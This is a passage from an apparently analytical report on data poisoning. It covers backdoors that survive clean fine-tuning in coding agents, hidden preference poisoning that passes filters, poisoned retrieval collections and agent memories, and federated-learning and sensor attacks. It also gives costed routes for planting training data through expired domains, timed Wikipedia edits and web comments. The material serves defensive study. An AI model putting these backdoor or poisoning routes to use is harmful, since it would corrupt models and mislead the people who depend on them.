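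*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a poisoned model and trains it further on clean data. Zhan and colleagues gave three coding models a backdoor that worked every time. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate to between 7% and 20%, and reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed that rate. These results aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates and the reinforcement learning for only 150 steps. An attacker can also strengthen the backdoor before handing over the model. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for the ordinary version.

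### Poison that looks harmless

All of these backdoors rely on examples that contain something objectionable, such as a strange command, which a sufficiently careful filter might find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poison with no objectionable content. They tried to make a model favour a chosen subject (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin). They had one model answer everyday questions while secretly favouring the subject, removed every answer in which a filter could detect the preference, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers look like ordinary short replies, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a request to explain what an API is.

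The preference carried over even to models from a different company. After fine-tuning on the pro-UK answers of Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favourites. The rate was close to zero when GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on similar answers written without the secret instruction.

Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defences that act on the data before training. In one, a language model was given an exact description of the attack and the subject it favoured, and removed examples that looked suspicious, but it found less than 6% of the poisoned ones. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom 56% of the time when trained on the filtered data and 44% when trained on the paraphrased data.

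Draganov and colleagues don't know exactly what carries the preference. A plausible guess is that it is spread over many small word choices. One answer that the informed filter removed from the pro-UK set was a list of things people forget to buy for a party. It included "bin liners", which the rewriting model changed to "trash bags". Few of the other answers contain even that small a clue.

The claim that poison survived 11 defences needs qualification. One of the 11 was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. Another, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini but failed on the other three subjects. Rewriting cut mentions of Reagan in the same model from 78% to 24%, a larger effect than the "marginal reductions" described in the study's summary. However, none of the defences was reliable across subjects, and a real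 defender would have much less information about the attack than these defences used.

A bigger limitation is that the datasets in the main experiments contained only poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the share that was poisoned. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The difference makes sense because a general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean examples shift back towards normal, but clean data contains nothing to counteract a secret trigger. Diluting suspect data with clean data, as some official guidance advises, should therefore help against this attack but do little against a backdoor.

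Draganov and colleagues also built a triggered version of the attack, in which a mention of Reagan made the model favour Catholicism, using equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. This version also worked despite the informed filter and the rewriting. Direct questioning of the finished models raised suspicion about the always-on version every time, but it also did so in 30% of checks on an unpoisoned model. It worked much less well on the triggered version.

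### Poisoned documents and memories

Poisoned text can affect a model's answers sooner through retrieval than through training, because the model reads retrieved text when it answers. If someone plants a false notice that the ring road is closed, the city's system can mislead drivers as soon as its search software indexes the notice. The same notice in a web crawl has no effect until a developer trains a new model on it, perhaps months later.

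To succeed, planted text has to rank among the few documents that the software passes to the model and then influence the model's answer. The first step can do damage before any instruction in the text takes effect. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes how a page that closely matches a question can push genuine evidence out of that small group. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The study measures only which documents are retrieved, so it doesn't show how often the final answer would be wrong.

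The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Later tests allow the attacker fewer planted passages. In *InceptionRAG* (2026), the attacker plants two per question in collections of up to 8.8 million documents, and the model reads ten passages before answering. The poisoned share of the whole collection is a poor guide to the risk, because two documents are about 0.00002% of a collection that size but a fifth of what the model reads if both are retrieved.

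A large collection still offers some protection. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document for each of 3,452 questions, and success generally fell as the collection grew, because more genuine documents competed to be retrieved. A common question with many good sources should therefore be harder to attack than an obscure one. Human review offers limited protection. Ten annotators with experience in language research marked only 14.7% of the planted documents as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of those made with the older PoisonedRAG method.

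Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes they save in one session and look up in later ones. A poisoned note can therefore keep affecting an agent long after the conversation or web page that produced it. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with clean memories. With poisoned memories, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards the attacker's target. A defence that cleans the memory reduced this to 27%. Notes that arrived through tools or from other agents did more harm than notes from the user. This is a concern for connected systems because outsiders can often reach those channels without an account.

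*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that letting an agent save and look up notes freely improves its performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection cover only part of the problem.

Retrieval and training differ most in how poisoned text can be removed. Once an operator finds a false notice, deleting it from the collection stops the model from reading it again. A developer can't delete a document from a trained model this way, and has to either retrain the model without it or fine-tune the model on clean data and accept that some of the backdoor may survive, as Zhan and colleagues found.

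Memory lies somewhere in between, because an agent's notes are easy to delete but can be hard to trace. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that deleting a malicious email leaves behind any notes an agent has already made from it. Replacing the model doesn't help either, because the new model will read the old notes. If the agent has passed the email's instruction on to other agents, it can pick the instruction up again from them after it has been cleaned.

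### Getting the records in

In all of these experiments, the researchers inserted the poison themselves. Souly and colleagues mixed their documents directly into the training text, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to a web collection that others had already prepared. The poison therefore never had to get past the crawlers and filters that determine which pages a developer keeps. This gap matters more for half a million documents than for 250, because the half million all promote the same command and web address, and a developer who counted how often unfamiliar addresses appear next to download commands might well notice them.

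The fine-tuning studies assume the attacker has even more control. Syros and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues let the attacker train and publish the whole model. That is realistic for someone who downloads a stranger's model, but it is little evidence of what a contractor could do by slipping a few bad examples into a company's own dataset. In the main tests in *Phantom Transfer*, the attacker supplies all the fine-tuning examples. To match those conditions, the city in the earlier example would have to buy its entire fine-tuning set from the attacker.

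In experiments on retrieval, too, the attacker usually starts with access. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a defence, assumes that the attacker understands the system and can already add documents to its collection. Assuming such access is reasonable for a collection that includes public web pages or a wiki that anyone can edit, but much less reasonable for a company's internal files, which the attacker would first have to find a way to reach.

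Researchers have started to criticise each other's attacks on agent memory for relying on unrealistic conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-examines an attack whose inventors reported planting their notes more than 95% of the time and succeeding more than 70% of the time on most datasets. It argues that those figures come largely from idealised settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many attacks require direct access to the memory or the user's own login. It also describes an attack through web pages that works only if the agent saves the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent.

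Laboratory success rates can understate or overstate what a real attacker would achieve. They can be too low because researchers tried only the attacks they had thought of, and a criminal with more time might find a more effective one. The choice of attack can make a large difference. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the largest model with the file-path trigger, prose documents were about thirty times as successful as imitation transcripts. The rates can be too high because most of the tests supply the trigger every time, while a real attacker may also have to find a way to get the trigger into the model's input.

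As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had looked for but not found a public case in which someone planted a dormant instruction in agents, triggered it later and caused large-scale damage. Each step has worked in a laboratory, and some related attacks have happened outside one.

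## Experiments with poisoned device and network data

Planted text has to get past crawlers and filters, but anyone who holds a connected device can change what it measures without touching its software. Wrapping a hand around a thermometer, for example, raises the temperature it reports. Security researchers call it spoofing when someone feeds a sensor a false signal. A radio transmitter that imitates navigation satellites, for instance, can make nearby receivers report the wrong location.

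### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

The handcart of phones in the city example has a real precedent in *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), where the artist Simon Weckert describes pulling 99 smartphones through Berlin in a handcart to create a traffic jam on Google Maps. Maps estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of people's phones, so 99 phones at walking pace looked like a queue of cars. The map showed the empty street in red, which can send drivers another way.

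Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where Google Maps showed a huge traffic jam although the street held a crowd of people and there was hardly a car nearby. In an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), he said the project took more than a year to plan. Each phone needed its own Google account and SIM card, and he ran navigation on all of them to be safe. He couldn't afford to buy them all, so he borrowed some and rented the rest for a single day. Others have since created a false jam with as few as 20 phones.

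The trick worked only while the cart kept moving and no car drove past at normal speed, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). A plausible explanation for the effect of a passing car is that slow phones might belong to pedestrians, but a phone moving at 50 km/h shows that the road is open. A single accurate reading could therefore outweigh 99 misleading ones, which would confine the attack to nearly empty streets. If Maps works this way, one phone that falsely reported a normal speed might hide a real jam, but Weckert didn't test that.

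Google replied with a joke about carts and camels, but a Google Maps engineer wrote that he believed the stunt was possible. In a fuller statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *Faking a Traffic Jam on Google Maps With 99 Spare Phones* (2020), Google said it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognise a wagon. Weckert kept the date secret to protect the accounts he had used, so outsiders can't check how long the jam lasted or whether it diverted anyone.

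### Poisoned training records

A false traffic jam disappears from the map when the phones that caused it leave the street, but it may remain in the stored records, and a model trained on those records will learn from it. Most experiments on this problem concern intrusion detection, in which a model monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. An intruder who can corrupt the model's training data might cause it to miss the intrusion.

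Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, poisoned three public collections of device traffic. One covers 105 devices and 33 types of attack, another covers industrial equipment, and the third comes from devices infected with Mirai and Bashlite, two programs that hijack devices for use in attacks. Replacing correct labels with wrong ones did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and a deep neural network lost the most accuracy. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, held up better. Disguising attacks as normal traffic did serious harm only on the 105-device collection. Injecting extreme values was also most harmful on that collection. Adding made-up abnormal records had milder effects, mainly on logistic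 regression.

Wulnye and colleagues don't state what share of the records they corrupted. A 40% loss would be alarming if 1% of the labels were wrong, but unsurprising if half were. It is also unclear whether the test records kept their correct labels. If they didn't, part of the loss comes from counting the model's correct answers as errors.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) do give the shares in *Online AutoML*. They used IoTID20, a public collection of device traffic, to test five models that update themselves as each new record arrives. Two are single decision trees and three combine the votes of many trees. In one attack, they flipped the labels of some training records. In the other, they kept the labels but randomly shifted each measurement in a record by up to 10% of its range. The table shows accuracy without any defence.

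| Model | No poison | 40% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Noise in 40% of records | Noise in all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 5.8% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 94.2% |
| Streaming random patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

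The two single trees' accuracy probably held up with 40% of the labels flipped only because they always guessed the more common class. About 94.2% of the records belong to that class, so this strategy scores 94.2%. Three of the five models scored exactly that on unpoisoned data, and their other reported scores fit the same strategy. After 40% of the labels are flipped, that class still makes up about 59% of the training labels, so the guess stays the same. When all the labels are flipped, the other class becomes more common in the training data, so the guess reverses and accuracy drops to 5.8%.

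The noise results are odd too. Leveraging bagging fell to 60.7% with noise in 40% of the records but reached 94.2% with noise in all of them, and the adaptive random forest improved with some noise. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so the table can't support a ranking of the models.

They also tested adversarial training, a defence that adds deliberately poisoned examples to each training batch so that the model learns to handle them. Its best result against label flipping was 90.6% accuracy, for the streaming random patches model with every label flipped, which is still worse than always guessing the more common class. The defence probably reached that accuracy because it also flips labels, and flipping a flipped label restores it. On clean data, the defence cut that model's accuracy to 11.2%.

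Flipped labels can also affect models that recognise what a person is doing from the movements of a phone or watch. In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find such labels in three public datasets, one recorded with an iPhone 6s in people's front pockets. They gave each language model a stretch of sensor readings labelled, for example, "sitting" when the person was standing, and asked whether the label was right.

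Without examples, GPT-4 detected all 14 label swaps between similar activities in the iPhone data and supplied the correct label for 13. ChatGPT-3.5 missed three. With three examples of each activity, every model detected every swap. But Mithsara and colleagues showed the models only poisoned records, so a program that labelled everything poisoned would also have scored 100%. They didn't measure how often the models would reject good data, or how much the false labels would have harmed an activity recogniser.

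### Attacks on federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker can poison either the data on a device or the update that the device sends. A round begins when the server chooses some of the participating devices and sends them the current model. Once they have trained it and returned their changes, the server averages the changes and adds the result to the model:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i.$$

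Here G is the model, Δᵢ is the change from device i, and the weight wᵢ is that device's share of the round's training data. The server sends the new model to another set of devices, and the process repeats.

Suppose six cars each send a change to one number in the traffic model, and the changes count equally in the average. Five honest cars send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. A malicious car sends −11. The average of all six is −1.0, so the number falls by 1.0 when it should have risen by 1.0.

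The server could instead use the median, which is the middle value or, with an even number of cars, the average of the two middle values. Here that is 0.95. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.95. Neither result would change if the malicious car sent −1,100 instead of −11. A third method, norm-bounding, shrinks any update that exceeds a set size. With a limit of 1.5, the malicious car's update shrinks to −1.5 and the average is about 0.58.

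The malicious car can pull the median and the trimmed mean down to the same 0.95 by sending 0.8. One of the honest cars also sent 0.8, so the server has no outlier to find. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that shift the combined result while keeping each value within the normal range. Small shifts can add up over many rounds, as in the attacks that Karimireddy and colleagues describe.

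Trimming also requires guessing the number of attackers. If a second malicious car sends −11 and the server still discards only one value from each end, the trimmed mean falls to −1.44, while the median falls only to 0.9.

As in the bridge example, these methods can discard honest data from unusual users. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared the methods with no attack present, using a standard set of small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated devices. Plain averaging, trimmed means and norm-bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, reached 46.9%.

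### How many devices an attacker needs

Researchers disagree about whether such attacks threaten real systems, mainly over how many devices an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that earlier studies of attacks on a model's general accuracy assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's phone keyboard, which learns this way, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They argue that a realistic attacker could corrupt the data on at most about 0.1% of devices, and could send arbitrary updates from at most about 0.01%, because that requires breaking into the devices.

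Their argument is partly economic. An attacker would have to buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, or rent a network of hijacked ones. Either way, the attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much control over people's phones could make more money by stealing the owners' passwords.

At these lower shares, corrupted data reduced accuracy by two percentage points or less on all three test datasets, even with plain averaging. Malicious updates from 0.01% of devices did more harm, cutting accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. A ten-point loss caused by one device in 10,000 is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plain averaging as "highly robust". That description fits systems with a simple defence such as norm-bounding much better, since attacks from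 even 1% of devices reduced their accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

Many systems may lack such a defence. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms, of which only three offer protection against poisoning. All three include Krum, which did badly on the photographs. However, 12 support differential privacy, which usually limits the size of each update and so provides some norm-bounding as a side effect. Seven support secure aggregation, which protects drivers' privacy by showing the server only the sum of the updates. This also hides the individual values that the server needs to calculate a median.

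Chen and colleagues also found that poisoning attacks became less reliable under practical conditions, and some stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. One reason is that servers choose devices at random, while many studies put a fixed number of attackers in every round. If a server picks ten of 100 devices each round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked.

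Another of their calculations makes attacks look harder than they are. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance for one particular device. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 devices would have at least one device in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

Attackers may be able to use fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of attacks on a simulated system with 3,400 honest devices, defended by norm-bounding. Its figures work out at $1 per fake device and $100 per compromised one. When fake devices made up 5% of the total, the attack cost $179 and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Compromising 5% of the devices cost $17,000 and reduced accuracy by 3.0 points. When fake devices made up 30% of the total, the attack cost $1,458 and reduced accuracy by 17 points.

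Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude attacks with fake accounts by assuming that the service can already keep them out. Weckert's 99 accounts are a reason not to take that for granted, though his phones were real. At the same price per device, adding enough fakes to make up 5% of a billion-user service would cost about $53 million, so the attack is a bigger worry for a city's traffic app than for Google's keyboard. Requiring each device to sign its data with a key built into its hardware could raise the price of a fake.

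Researchers have since tried to design attacks that meet the sceptics' conditions. The experiments in *BadSampler* (2024) stay within all the practical limits set by Shejwalkar and colleagues. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack that does not require malicious devices to coordinate, and tests it on up to 10,000 simulated devices. The damage grew as the share of malicious devices rose from 1% to 30%, but even 1% is at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for this kind of attack. A defence called FLTrust stopped the attack by comparing devices' updates with one that the server computed from its own small trusted dataset.

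Most of these experiments measure a fall in general accuracy, so they provide little evidence about backdoors. They also rarely use data from real device networks. Researchers often use handwriting, photographs and shopping records instead, which are convenient because others have used them for years, but these data don't change from week to week as network traffic does.

### Data passed between machines

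Vehicles may soon share what they perceive as well as what they learn. Abdullahi, Bahrami and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between Security, Privacy and Trust in 6G-enabled Intelligent Transportation Systems*, expect 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to let cars exchange three-dimensional maps and live video. A car with a better view could then alert another to a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, but a malicious car could also make others brake by reporting a pedestrian who doesn't exist. Averaging the cars' reports offers little protection because only one car may be able to see the spot, and a signature can't show whether a report is true.

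The survey classifies such threats without testing them. It gives a planned network delay of under 100 microseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels less than 3 millimetres. Speed alone needn't rule out checking the data. A car at 100 km/h would travel about 28 centimetres during a check that took a hundredth of a second, which is often acceptable.

Mobile networks increasingly rely on models trained on their own measurements. The 5G standard includes a Network Data Analytics Function, which collects data from other parts of the network and returns predictions, such as where a phone will go next. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) describes a working version built on open-source 5G software. In it, the part of the network that manages connections responds to the predictions automatically, so a false measurement could change how the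 network handles users' connections before any engineer sees the error.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes how poisoned data could enter an open radio access network, where software from different suppliers can help manage the base stations, for example by moving phones from a crowded cell to a quieter one. The models that guide these moves use signal measurements from the phones, and nothing checks whether someone has manipulated the measurements. Hijacked phones could send false measurements that cause the models to estimate the quality of service incorrectly. The network stores both the measurements and the incorrect estimates, then retrains the models on them, so other customers' phones get worse decisions later. The attack assumes detailed knowledge of the models, which a phone's owner would not normally have.

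Evidence from live networks is scarce. *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* (2024) examines attacks on a model that predicts phones' movements, but leaves out events that draw large crowds, when legitimate data would look most like an attack. Evidence for 6G is even scarcer. Tahboub, Bodige and Tipping (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in the Transition from 5G to 6G Networks*, found that the AI models in the studies they reviewed all relied on simulation. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, expect 6G to support 5 to 10 times as many connections in a given area as 5G. The networks would also use radio signals to detect objects that carry no device and so can't sign any data.

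### Telling drift from an attack

A network operator who notices a change in the data has to decide whether real conditions have changed or someone is tampering with the data. The NSA and its partner agencies offer the rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. A new bridge that doubles the traffic on a road causes data drift. If the city lowers the road's speed limit to 30 km/h, the result is concept drift, because a speed reading of 30 no longer means congestion. Concept drift can make a model wrong even when the readings look the same as before, so a program that watches only the readings may miss it.

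Data often changes abruptly without an attack. The crowd that gave Weckert his idea suddenly produced the same false jam as his handcart. A burst water main, a football match or a software update across a carmaker's fleet could also change the data within minutes. An operator who treated every jump as an attack would discard data just when it was most useful to the model.

Treating gradual change as harmless is dangerous because an attacker can alter the data slowly. Suppose the traffic system raises an alarm whenever average journey times change by more than 2% from one week to the next. An attacker who inflates them by 1% a week would never set it off, but after a year the times would be about 68% too high. Comparing each week with the original clean data would reveal the inflated times, but it would also flag genuine changes in traffic over the year. *Theory of Continual Learning Against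 Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes frequent attacks that each have a limited effect from rare attacks of unlimited size.

Experiments also give reason to doubt automatic alarms. Nwokoye and colleagues ran a detector that raises an alarm when a model's errors come closer together. For the Hoeffding tree, it raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 with 40% of labels flipped. For leveraging bagging, the same poisoning increased the alarms from none to 15. No alarm coincided with a poisoned record in any label-flipping test. This result is hard to interpret because every training label was false in some of those tests, so any alarm during training should have coincided with a poisoned record. But the alarm counts alone show that the detector did not reliably indicate poisoning.

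A more careful attacker can design poisoned data to evade detectors. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked models that robots use to predict the results of their actions. They changed a small share of the recorded results, keeping the changes close to the model's normal errors. The robots' performance dropped sharply, and the poisoned data escaped every detector tested, including one that adds up small deviations over time to catch gradual change. The robots were simulated, the attacker in the main tests had full knowledge of the model, and nobody had adapted the detectors to this attack.

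Attackers may also target the detectors that warn when malware has changed too much for a classifier to recognise. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on the classifier worked differently against the detector because the two use different techniques. Testing the classifier's security therefore doesn't show that the detector is safe, but an attacker may have to fool both.

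The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Checking whether independent sources show the same change is more useful. If the bridge has slowed traffic, both the drivers' phones and the city's own road sensors should show the slowdown. If only the phones show it, the city has a reason to investigate before retraining. The check is much less useful when the sources overlap. For example, a navigation company's traffic speeds and a mobile operator's location records can come from the same phones.

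## Measurements of how much of the public web an attacker can reach

Laboratory experiments on poisoning usually start with the bad records already in the dataset. Whether an outsider could put them there depends on how developers collect their data, and researchers can measure that without poisoning anything. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured two ways an outsider could insert records, by buying abandoned web addresses that a dataset links to and by editing Wikipedia just before it is copied on a schedule.

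### Abandoned web addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses. Publishers share lists instead of pictures because the pictures can fill hundreds of terabytes and copying them raises copyright and privacy problems. But the picture at an address can change after the publisher lists it. If the owner of a domain (the part of an address that names the site) stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses, while the captions in the dataset stay the same.

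Carlini and colleagues searched ten datasets for expired domains in 2022. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images, and $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05%. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year building the list and the domains of some early entries had already expired.

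To test whether so few images could affect a model, the researchers replaced some images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. For each of ten objects, they took 1,000 images whose captions named the object and replaced them with one unrelated picture. The model classified that picture as the object in six of the ten cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in nine cases out of ten. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the dataset.

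Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They excluded ordinary web crawlers by counting a visitor only if it fetched at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains and if at least half of its requests were for those images. They recorded more than 800 downloads in six months. Their server returned an error for every image request, but an attacker's server could have sent a poisoned image.

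They also checked whether someone had already tried this by looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the originals, they found one such domain, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the more than 4 million domains where a picture had changed, so they could have missed a small attack.

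The problem has been only partly fixed since then. Six of the datasets now include hashes, a kind of checksum, for their images. But *img2dataset*, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests in the study, does not check them by default, according to its PyPI page. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes. When LAION (2024) reissued its largest dataset with known links to suspected child abuse material removed, it again published links rather than images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoided the problem by storing the images instead of linking to them.

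Developers still build datasets from lists of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a crawl that had worked through 372 million of 941 million addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes collecting 100,000 images from an older list and repeatedly drawing replacements from a reserve of 1.7 million links, because an unpredictable share of the links were dead. Some dead links, though not all, will point to domains that are for sale.

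### Snapshots of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. If a false statement is online when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

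In 2022, a program copied English Wikipedia into a snapshot twice a month, starting on the 1st and 20th and taking nearly a day each time. It went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could use one snapshot to predict when the program would next copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid. From these two results, and counting doubtful cases as failures, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

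The 6.5% figure is more useful as the success rate of a malicious edit than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how the study describes it. Poisoning that share would require editing every article within about a day, and Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive users. Even getting 250 altered articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, and the volunteers would probably notice that many. A handful of altered articles is much more realistic. The estimate also rests on edits that somebody eventually reverted, so a subtle falsehood that nobody notices would be more likely to get into a snapshot.

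Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets. Across the editions studied, the success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Of the vandalism that volunteers eventually caught on English Wikipedia, they had undone about half within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

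The snapshot system has since changed, but for other reasons. In January 2026 Wikimedia (2026) cut the schedule to one snapshot a month and began publishing files from a new export system. The stated aim in Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* was to guarantee a level of service. The plans for these changes include neither a random order nor a delay for review. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a poisoned copy remains the latest one for longer. The new system builds its files from a stored table of page histories, so the timings from 2022 may not apply to it. However, many existing tools use the old system's articles-only file, which Wikimedia had no plan to remove.

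### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published training collection. Almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach these pages by posting comments on other people's websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in the finished training data:

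$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters}).$$

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. For the first probability, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them.

For the second, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to extract plain text from web pages. The planted comment remained in the extracted text 71.9% of the time.

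The last step was Dolma 3's filtering. Simple rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages. An English-language filter passed 40.4% of what remained, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages after that. Together the filters let through about 5.5%, so the chance for the whole route is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data, the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would therefore take about 190,000 attempts. That is roughly one page in 11,000 of the 2.16 billion in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive.

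An attempt here means picking a crawled page at random, and most of those pages don't accept comments. An attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Better targeting could reduce the number much more, because the filters accept or reject whole pages and the software is public. In the tests, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with their original comments, and 5.5% passed with planted ones. If an attacker posted only on pages that already passed, perhaps three-quarters would still pass with the new comment, and fewer than 500 comments might be enough. The wording of the comment seems to matter much less than the choice of page. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often.

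Other considerations make the attack look harder, most importantly that Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allow anonymous comments. The comments they replaced in the stored pages had already got past any moderators and spam filters, and a planted comment might not. In a separate, larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, they would need about 820,000 random attempts instead of 190,000, though they would still post about 6,300 comments. The calculation also covers only pages already in the crawl, so it ignores the risk that the crawler never returns to a page after the attacker posts there.

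It is also doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Those documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50, so 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much poisoned text. No experiment has shown that this is enough.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment system, about 73 million pages in the October archive. The poison would be only a few dozen words on each page.

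All these figures come from one open set of filters. The leading AI companies run their own crawlers and keep their filtering methods largely private, so their rates could be higher or lower. A developer who removed comment sections before training would close this route completely, but would also lose a lot of genuine discussion.

### Advertisements and rewriting

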